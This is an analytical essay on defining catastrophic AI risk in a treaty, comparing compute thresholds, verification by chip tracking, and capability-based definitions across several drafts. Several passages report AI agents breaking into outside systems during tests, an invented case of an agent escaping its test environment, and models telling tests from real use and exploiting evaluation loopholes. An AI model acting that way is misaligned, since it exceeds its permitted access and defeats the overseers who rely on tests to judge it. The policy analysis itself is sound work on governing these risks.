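# Drafting a treaty definition of catastrophic AI risk

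## What a treaty definition of catastrophic AI risk has to do

A treaty on catastrophic AI risk would be an agreement among states to prevent the worst harms that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause, such as a pandemic started with an AI-designed pathogen, or an AI system that its operators can no longer stop. It would leave the rest of AI policy, from copyright to hiring software, to other laws. Its drafters therefore have to write a scope clause, which states which systems, activities or events the treaty applies to.

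A scope clause imposes no duty by itself. For example, a treaty article might read, "Each party shall prohibit the training of covered models without a licence." The prohibition is the duty, and its scope depends on the definition of "covered models", which would normally appear in a separate article near the front. Negotiators can change one without the other. They could keep the definition and soften the ban into a duty to notify, or keep the ban and narrow the class of models. States are likely to bargain over both at once, because a loose definition burdens them far more when the duty is to stop work than when it is to file a form. A treaty can also have several scope clauses, with a reporting duty for a wide class of systems and a ban for a much smaller one.

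Public demands for AI rules tend to set out duties without defining their scope. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), writing as head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable if their systems cause "significant harm", and halt "the most dangerous capabilities", in particular recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. An official could not enforce the halt without knowing which capabilities count, or prosecute an executive without knowing how much harm is significant. A treaty has less room than a campaign statement to leave these terms undefined, because the customary rules of interpretation begin with the ordinary meaning of the words, and "dangerous" has no ordinary meaning that an inspector could apply.

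### Too wide and too narrow

If the definition is too broad, states will see the treaty as general AI regulation under another name. The US government is already wary of such regulation. *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House's account of the summit, lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who led the US delegation. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, Kratsios favours sector-by-sector rules. The summit's declaration stressed voluntary, industry-led measures, whereas the declaration from the first such summit, at Bletchley in 2023, concentrated on safety. In September, according to Aguirre, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

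A narrow clause might not win such a government over, because Kratsios objected to global governance as such, and a small treaty is still global governance. But there is some evidence that it could. In the same month, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Catastrophic risk is a much smaller subject than AI governance, and both governments evidently thought it worth a leaders' meeting.

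Keeping the definition narrow takes effort. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, named three sources of risk: loss of control of autonomous systems, misuse to create biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and pervasive political and socio-economic disruption (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). The third would bring in elections and jobs. Scientists also find it hard to stay narrow. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) deliberately limited the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey that governments commissioned after Bletchley, to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, but still kept chapters on labour markets and human autonomy. The extra breadth matters little in a survey, but in a treaty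 each added subject brings in another ministry with its own objections.

The opposite mistake is to define the risk so narrowly that the treaty leaves out real dangers. A clause limited to the largest models misses a small one that has acquired the same skills, and a clause limited to weapons misses cases where operators lose control of a system and no weapon is involved. Some developers will also build models just below whatever line the treaty draws if that exempts them from a burdensome duty, so a gap that looks minor at signing may matter more each year.

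### The position in December 2026

No treaty limited to catastrophic AI risk is in force, but drafts exist. One, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in California, sets its limits mainly by the amount of computing used in training. In the autumn of 2026, governments and companies produced a series of declarations and one voluntary accord.

On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a declaration on frontier models, the most capable AI models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cited as one reason for alarm that capable systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The signatories wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), which counted 21 countries and the European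 Commission; Aguirre counted 22 countries. Five days later, Balakrishnan went further towards law by asking states to explore a UN framework convention, which Garekar describes as a broad treaty of principles and institutions on which later action can build, like the UN's convention on climate change. Turkey's president made a similar call.

The White House Accord of 29 September, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, took a different approach. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that provides for "four layers of controls and auditing" and mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding", which means it is voluntary. Its full title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not show which AI systems it covers, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence"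 for all AI.

Two more texts followed in November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) records its signatories' shared responsibility for building advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available. That aim covers the whole technology, not only its worst dangers. On 30 November, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four "guardrails" for the Manchester Compact, an agreement that Britain hopes to reach during its G20 presidency in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the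 public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. A negotiator could build a catastrophe treaty on the first guardrail, but the fourth is so broad that it could justify regulating almost anything.

### Terms that any draft has to use

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the data and goals the developer has chosen. A model usually has billions of weights. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and change it. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, and after that nobody can recall the copies.

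Drafters often measure training in FLOP (floating-point operations), a count of the arithmetic done. If one chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, a realistic rate for recent hardware, a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP would keep 100,000 chips busy for about 58 days. That many chips need a very large data centre with a power supply to match. A run of 5×10^23 FLOP would take the same time on 100 chips, which fit in a room.

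Ratification is the step after signature by which a state formally agrees to be bound, commonly with its legislature's approval, and it can take years. An annex is a part of the treaty that follows the main text and contains details such as numbers and lists. Negotiators often let the parties change an annex by a simpler procedure than the main text requires, so it is the best place for any figure that will go out of date.

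### Three tests for a definition

A scope clause for this kind of treaty should be narrow, verifiable and stable. It is narrow if it covers the catastrophic cases and little else. It is verifiable if others, such as a rival state or an inspectorate, can check whether a system or an act meets the definition without taking the developer's word for it. It is stable if the words agreed at signature still describe the same danger ten years later, even though the technology has changed.

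The tests for a definition conflict, and the conflict between being narrow and being verifiable is probably the hardest to avoid. States want to prevent a disaster, which nobody can measure before it happens. An inspector can measure a proxy, such as the amount of computing used in training, but a proxy covers harmless systems and misses some dangerous ones. If the drafters instead define the danger by what a model can do, compliance is harder to check. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become more difficult, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation. They also note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such doubt is a sound reason for a company to be cautious, but it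 is a weak basis for one state to accuse another of breaking a treaty, unless the treaty fixes in advance who bears the burden of proof.

A treaty definition has to be both verifiable and stable, but these requirements conflict because the easiest things to check are numbers, and numerical limits go out of date. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come after a model's initial training, for instance from refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing while it produces an answer. A limit that counts only the computing used in initial training therefore becomes a less accurate guide to what a model can do, even though the count remains exact.

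General wording lasts longer. Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems will be as easy to understand in 2036 as it is now. However, it applies to every AI system, including those that could not hurt anyone, and an inspector could not tell from it what to look for. Drafters can reduce this conflict between durability and precision by putting the principle in the main text and the number in an annex, but states would then have to ratify a treaty whose scope may later change. Waiting for better evidence before fixing either one also carries risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that do not work and delay can leave societies exposed.

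### Five invented test cases

Definitions are easier to compare when they are applied to the same facts. The five cases in the table, including their figures, are invented.

| Case | What it is | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| A | A general model that people use harmlessly | 5×10^26 FLOP |
| B | A small model distilled from A, with most of A's skill in biology and cyber operations | 5×10^23 FLOP |
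| C | A narrow model for biological design | 5×10^22 FLOP |
| D | A merger of two open-weight models | No new training |
| E | An agent that leaves its test environment and enters an outside system, injuring nobody | Not specified |

Case A tests whether a definition covers too much. Any rule based on size will cover A, and A's developer will object that the model has done no harm. The objection is fair but incomplete, because a model that has been used harmlessly so far can still have dangerous abilities, and because A is the source of B. B is a smaller model distilled from A, which means it was trained on A's outputs. This took a thousandth of the computing that A took, an amount available to a modest company or a university, and B kept most of the skills relevant to a catastrophe treaty. A clause that covers A but omits B leaves out the more dangerous model.

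C took even less computing, a ten-thousandth of A's total, which the hundred chips imagined above could do in under six days. It cannot hold a conversation or write software. Bengio and colleagues limit their report to general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A treaty with the same limit would exclude C, however good it was at designing pathogens. C might equally be a tool for designing vaccines, and the same weights could serve both purposes.

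The difficulty with D is finding an act to regulate. Merging combines the weights of existing models by simple arithmetic, such as averaging. Someone with two downloaded models can do it without a training run, so a duty that applies when training begins would never apply to D. A drafter could add up the computing used to train the two original models, but the person who merged them may not know those figures, and the original developers may never learn of the merger.

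Of the five, only E is an event. A treaty that defines only models would cover it, if at all, through the size or ability of the model driving the agent, and a treaty that waits for deaths or large losses would not cover it. E is also the closest of the five to recent events. Aguirre recounts that AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their agents at other companies. The signatories of the White House Accord committed to ensuring that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording fits E closely and sets no minimum level of harm. It would also cover a trivial intrusion that an engineer noticed and closed within a minute,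 so a treaty that adopted it would need another basis for treating E as a warning of catastrophe and the trivial intrusion as an ordinary security fault.

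## Defining the risk by training compute

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals for an AI safety treaty made since 2023 and found that most define the systems they cover by a compute threshold, a number of training FLOP above which a duty or a ban applies. Drafters care about compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Researchers have repeatedly observed the link between compute and capability, but it isn't guaranteed to hold, and no particular number of FLOP is dangerous in itself.

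### Why drafters choose it

Two governments that distrust each other can still agree on what 10^24 FLOP means. A developer also knows, at least roughly, how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because it has to decide how many chips to reserve and for how long. A regulator can therefore refuse permission before the model exists, which it couldn't do if it relied on tests of the model's abilities.

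*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that if a treaty stops a catastrophically dangerous model before training, its parties have to monitor a limited number of very large sites, rather than every small cluster able to run the model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running a copy takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive, so a company that trained a dangerous model and then deleted it could not prove to a rival state that no copy survived.

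The large sites depend on a small number of suppliers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the lithography machines. Inspectors could count new AI chips as they leave the factory and follow them to a data centre, which they could also identify by its power supply and cooling equipment. They could not track a model's skill in biology or its developer's intentions in this way.

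### What inspectors could check

Existing laws make little use of this advantage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared the compute rules of several jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and found that all relied on figures reported by the developers themselves. A treaty between rivals would need more than self-reported figures.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the available verification methods. In the simplest, which could begin immediately, inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but they probably need better protection against tampering first.

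Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting" to show that known chips are not doing a forbidden training run. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then argues that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. A low threshold gives more protection against dangerous models, but it is much harder to verify. At its rated speed, one H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, would need about 280,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations. A site with 10,000 of them has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so a forbidden run of that size would take up only 4 per cent of its capacity, and inspectors would have to verify the other 96 per cent to rule it out. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy the whole site for almost four months.

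Inspectors would also have trouble telling what a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption alone would distinguish training from ordinary use if a state tried to disguise the training. Re-running part of the declared work is a stronger check, but it requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets. They are more optimistic about capping the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips, leaving enough for a model to answer users but too little for the chips to train a model jointly with distant groups. Most of the methods they describe still need years of research, although physical access can often substitute for the missing technology.

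Hidden sites are a worse problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, which draws 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 uses chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 fit in a twelve-metre container. If the owner actively conceals the site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. They count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and think about a million may have no traceable owner. At rated speed, 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, and 1,000 would do it in twelve days. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate of what satellites can see rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. On the public evidence, though, a treaty with a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP could not rely on satellites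 to find secret sites and would have to trace the chips.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed text of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds a limit of 10^23 FLOP on new post-training (further training of an existing model) to stop developers from evading the main ban by training in stages. Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025,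 so the rule would exempt home computers but cover a well-funded university laboratory.

The lower threshold and the cluster limit fit together. A version of the treaty text on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, rates one H100 at 990 × 10^12 operations a second. The rest is arithmetic:

- 16 chips × 990 × 10^12 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second
- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

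The largest cluster allowed to run unmonitored could therefore reach the monitored range in a week at full speed, or more realistically in two weeks. It would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24. Someone could try to evade the limit by linking several small clusters, so the definition also treats chips in different places as one cluster if they work on the same task or have a fast enough connection.

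These limits are far below the amount of compute companies already use for training. Scher and colleagues note that two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models but could not train others like these. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a threshold set too high could be fatal, while one set too low would only forgo benefits. They also expect training methods to improve before any treaty enters into force. This is a sound argument for a safety margin if one accepts their view of the stakes, but it gives no way to choose between 10^24 and, say, 10^25 FLOP.

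The draft treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for this, because a model might hide its ability and a real demonstration would destroy humanity. The next clause, the draft's central legal device, removes the need for a test. Any AI development that breaks the treaty's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A state that accuses another therefore has to prove only the size of the training run, not what the model can do or what its developer wanted.

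The presumption makes an untestable definition verifiable, but also broader. A company that secretly trained a very large translation model would break the limits, and the treaty would presume that it sought superintelligence, even if the facts clearly showed otherwise. The definition includes no procedure for rebutting the presumption, whereas the EU's AI Act lets a developer contest its own. The consequences could also be severe, because the draft allows sanctions, and as a last resort cyber or military action, on credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. The main safeguard is that the presumption applies only to unauthorised work. The treaty's technical body could approve specialised runs, for example for medicine, so a developer with an honest purpose would have a reason to seek approval first.

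As well as setting compute thresholds, this draft would restrict research that greatly increases what general-purpose models can do or greatly reduces the compute they need, because such research would undermine the thresholds. Inspectors would have to enforce that rule through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence rather than by counting chips. MIRI's terms, "significantly increase" and "dramatically reduce", are much closer to the vague language that compute thresholds were supposed to replace.

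### Other drafts, other numbers

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), used the same upper limit. It proposed a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP and national regulation above 10^21 FLOP. It called these thresholds "imperfect proxies" and required a review at least once a year. It also banned human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute. The draft therefore defined what it prohibited in two ways, by compute and by capability, with no presumption connecting them.

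The Miotti draft defined FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers commonly train in shorter number formats that are faster to compute. Under a literal reading of that definition, a training run that used only those formats would contain no FLOP. MIRI's text avoids this problem by counting either the 16-bit equivalent of all operations or the number of operations actually performed, whichever is higher.

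By 2025, *A Narrow Path*, a plan whose lead author was Miotti, proposed a licence requirement above 10^25 and a ban above 10^27, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The upper limit had risen a thousandfold in under two years.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, would use a training-compute threshold to determine which models must be audited. Developing a model above the threshold would remain legal, but a network of national AI safety institutes would audit the model and the developer's security and governance. The institutes could order a pause if they judged the risk unacceptable.

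The highest figures come from a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. The report is the subject of *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The group suggests a reference band of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, combined with demonstrated capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Systems in the band would face scrutiny for the risks of cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous behaviour that operators cannot control. The group based the band on what governments were already doing. South Korea's law and a Chinese standards framework both use a marker near 10^26 FLOP, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress proposes a comparable one.

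| Text | Duties begin at | Ban begins at | Main duty below any ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^21 | 10^24 | National regulation |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 | Licence |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | 10^22 | 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Strategic Foresight Group, 2026 | 10^26 to 10^27, with a capability condition | None | Testing and incident reports |

The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a million, and much of that gap comes from their different purposes. MIRI wants a level at which training is still safe with a margin to spare, so it goes well below the frontier. The Strategic Foresight Group wants a level that identifies today's most advanced systems and that governments will agree to, so it starts at the frontier. The dates of the proposals also matter, because a threshold that looked high in 2023 described fairly ordinary models two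 years later. So does the duty attached to the threshold, since a government will accept a low threshold for filing a report more readily than for a ban. Part of the gap is still a real dispute about risk, because anyone who thinks a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could lead to human extinction cannot accept a treaty that starts at 10^26.

### How many models cross the line

A compute threshold meant for a handful of systems may soon cover hundreds. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that no model on the market had reached 10^26 FLOP when the United States first used that threshold in a 2023 executive order. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model known to reach it, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027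 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its slower scenario gave 10 models and its faster one gave 80. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

Counting the models that have crossed a compute threshold is harder than projecting how many will. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 public models above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI marked the estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. Where developers had disclosed too little, it inferred the compute from test scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. In the second half of 2026, it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. The known cases do not yet confirm the projection of 30, but they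 do not refute it either, because a company can train a larger model without disclosing it. Inspectors with access to the chips would know, but outside observers are mostly guessing. Their estimates are therefore a poor basis for negotiating the threshold, and a treaty should include verification.

The projections also leave out many models, because Epoch AI counts only notable, publicly known models and treats versions built on the same base model as one. At 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's ban threshold, it knew of at least 324 models in 2025, but only 156 met its standard of notability. A treaty body that monitored everything above 10^22 FLOP would have to track far more models.

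### Better training methods

Better training methods let capable models stay under a fixed compute threshold, even as cheaper hardware pushes harmless ones over it. Researchers call this improvement in methods algorithmic progress and usually measure it by how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that this compute halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a halving time of two months. That estimate is based on the models that reached each score on a broad index with the least compute so far, averaged using weights chosen by judgement.

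The faster estimate may be more relevant to a treaty, since it tracks how little compute a latecomer needs to match an existing model. It may also overstate progress if small models do better on tests than in real use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compared models in a similar way, had too little data to determine whether progress depends on the scale of training, but any forecast that runs from 10^26 down to 10^22 has to assume that it does not.

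Case A took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model from scratch falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer will need 5 × 10^26 ÷ *r*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. The table gives the time until that amount drops below each threshold.

| Fixed threshold | Progress of 3 times a year | Progress of 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.5 years | 5 months |
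| 10^25 | 3.6 years | 11 months |
| 10^24 | 5.7 years | 18 months |
| 10^22 | 9.8 years | 32 months |

At the slower rate, a developer could lawfully train a model as capable as A in the middle of 2028 without reaching 10^26. If A was dangerous enough to justify the treaty, the new model would be too, but the treaty would not cover it. MIRI's ban, set a hundred times lower, would cover such models for about four more years at the slower rate but little more than one more at the faster. The compute needed could also fall suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. This is why they would restrict research. If the restrictions worked, *r* would stay close to one and the thresholds would keep covering equally capable models. Otherwise, the parties would have to lower the thresholds repeatedly,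 and inspectors would have to find smaller sites each time.

### Compute spent on answers

As Bengio and colleagues noted, models also gain ability from the compute they use while answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that all of them count training compute and none imposes a duty based on compute used afterwards. MIRI's definition has the same limit, because it counts a process as training only if it changes the model's weights. A model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP therefore stays below the ban however much compute it uses to answer.

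Training compute also predicts ability less well than it used to. Grok 4 had the largest initial training of any model at the time, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI policy publication Transformer.

Barnett's partial answer is that a model that becomes dangerous only when it runs on a great many chips will have to run in a large data centre, where the treaty's inspectors will already be. This helps only if the treaty controls hardware as well as training, as MIRI's does, rather than just setting a FLOP threshold. The inspectors would also have to check what the chips were running, and Barnett concedes that monitoring the use of models is substantially harder than restricting their training.

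### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. They reply that compute was only ever meant as an "initial filter", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues take from the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. The threshold identifies models that deserve a closer look, and decisions about those models then rest on other evidence. The alternatives are not obviously better. Training data quality has no standard measure, and a model's parameter count tracks its compute but is harder to monitor.

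The reply works well against the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models. If crossing the threshold only triggers an audit, a harmless model will pass and its developer will have lost some time and money. The reply does much less to answer the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold is never audited. The problem grows when a treaty covers only models that meet both a compute and a capability test. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, recommends a narrow binding core that applies only to systems above "a compute-and-capability threshold", modeled on the rules adopted after 2008 for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. A small model with exceptional skill in biology would not be covered, because it was trained with too little compute. Drafters could instead cover models that meet either test, but they would then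 need a way to find capable small models, which the compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

If a treaty bans training above a compute threshold, the threshold cannot be defended as a way of selecting models for examination. MIRI's upper threshold is a ban of this kind, with authorised exceptions, so it has to be justified as a limit in its own right.

### The five test cases

A, trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, exceeds the compute threshold in every draft, but the consequences differ. If its developer trained it before the treaty took effect, MIRI's draft would let people continue using it. Miotti's 2023 text bans possession and use as well as development. Under the Strategic Foresight Group's proposal, A falls within the compute band and would face scrutiny if it also showed capabilities well beyond its predecessors.

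B, the small model distilled from A, used 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 1/200 of the minimum for the Strategic Foresight Group's band. Under MIRI's draft, B's status depends on how the developer made it. If the developer trained a new model from scratch on A's outputs, B falls between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and needs approval and monitoring. If the developer started from an existing small model, the same work counts as post-training above 10^23 FLOP and is forbidden.

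C, the biological design model, falls under both low-threshold drafts because its training compute, 5 × 10^22, is above MIRI's threshold of 10^22 and Miotti's of 10^21. A weather prediction model of the same size would also meet both thresholds, since neither depends on what a model designs. Under MIRI's draft, C would probably be approved as a narrow scientific tool unless the inspectors recognised the danger themselves.

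Definitions based on training compute miss D almost entirely. Averaging the weights of two models does not optimise them, so it is not a training run under MIRI's definition. Miotti's wording, "the compute required to develop artificial intelligence systems", might allow a regulator to add up the compute used for the two original models, if the figures were known.

E, the agent that broke out of its test environment, is covered only if the model driving it was trained with enough compute. If that model were A, it would already have been above the threshold the day before the escape, and the escape would not have changed its status under any threshold in these drafts.

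## Defining the risk by what a model can do

A capability threshold applies a duty or a ban to any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into the controls of a power grid, regardless of how the model was made. The argument for it is that dangerous capabilities make a catastrophe possible, so two models that share them should fall under the same rule, even if one took a thousand times more computing power to train. The wording also lasts, because a clause about models that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent will mean the same in 2036, whatever training costs by then.

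In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued for replacing the compute thresholds in American law with a definition based on capabilities. It objected that compute thresholds can put models with identical capabilities under different rules. The think tank wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write a "dynamic definition" covering capabilities relevant to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and to revise it regularly in consultation with industry.

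Having an agency choose the capabilities and the levels would keep the definition narrow as the technology changes, but it leaves the hardest part to the agency. A legislature can delegate that choice to a body it funds and oversees, but states negotiating a treaty share no such body, and each will worry that a later revision could extend its obligations.

### The EU's combination of capability and compute

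The EU's AI Act defines the danger by capability and uses training compute as evidence of that capability. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, without a fixed figure. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission can amend the compute threshold.

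Under the EU's structure, the regulator has to establish only the size of the training run. The burden of proof then shifts to the developer, who has to produce evidence about what the model can do. A treaty could borrow this structure and keep most of the advantages of counting chips.

However, a developer that wants to use the rebuttal to escape the rules needs its model to do badly in tests, and it can get a low score without faking anything by trying only a few simple prompts and supplying no tools. The regulator therefore has to run the tests itself or prescribe how hard the developer must try to bring out the model's abilities. The rebuttal also depends on how a model compares with the best ones, not on how dangerous it is. In principle, a developer could show that its model is well behind them even if the model could help someone build a weapon. Like any compute filter, the presumption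 also misses capable models below its threshold.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

The EU's definition sets a relative threshold, since it covers the best models of the day. An absolute threshold covers every model with a specified ability, whenever someone builds it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example of such an ability from companies' safety policies: helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

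A model can quickly fall behind the leader without losing any of its abilities. Suppose a treaty covered all models within ten points of the leader on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* cites an Epoch estimate that the top score has been rising by 16.6 points a year. At that rate, a model level with the leader today would drop out of the treaty in about seven months (10 ÷ 16.6 = 0.6 years). If it could help design a pathogen today, it still could when the treaty stopped applying to it.

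An absolute threshold would still cover that model and every later model that matched it. As training gets cheaper, the number of covered models would grow until inspectors had to deal with universities and hobbyists. This growth would mean that the danger had really spread, unless defences such as vaccines and software patches had improved enough to make the same ability less harmful.

A relative threshold suits duties to test and report, because unfamiliar dangers will probably appear first in the most capable models and the number of models covered stays manageable. It works badly for a ban, because once a treaty prohibits the most advanced model, the next one becomes the most advanced and is prohibited too. Drafters could prevent this by fixing the date of the comparison, but that would make the threshold absolute.

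Drafters who choose an absolute threshold should describe an ability rather than a test score, because a test stops distinguishing between models once their scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 per cent in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting results. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't memorised the answer key cannot score much above 93 per cent, and a treaty threshold of 95 per cent would never have applied to any model.

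A combined index postpones this problem, but someone has to maintain it. Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index with hundreds of mostly internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public scores, so two states using different versions could disagree about the same model.

### How companies word their thresholds

Drafters looking for existing language might turn to the safety frameworks in which AI companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds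 often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions.

The benchmark was demanding, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. The scores reflect written commitments rather than what companies do, but a treaty also consists of written commitments. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 per cent overall, but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes thresholds. A drafter couldn't assemble a precise definition even by combining the best clauses from the companies' texts.

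Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so one company's lapse could lower the standard for the rest. Stelling and colleagues instead recommend pairing two measurable conditions, so that if a model reaches a stated level on a risk indicator, the company must pause unless the model's safeguards also reach a stated level. That form would suit a treaty. Vaguer wording has already created uncertainty in California, where a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

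### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This measure doesn't require anyone to list dangerous skills in advance.

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in a text. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average. Here are two invented models and a text of four tokens:

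| Model | Probability given to each correct token | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.04 | 2.8 |
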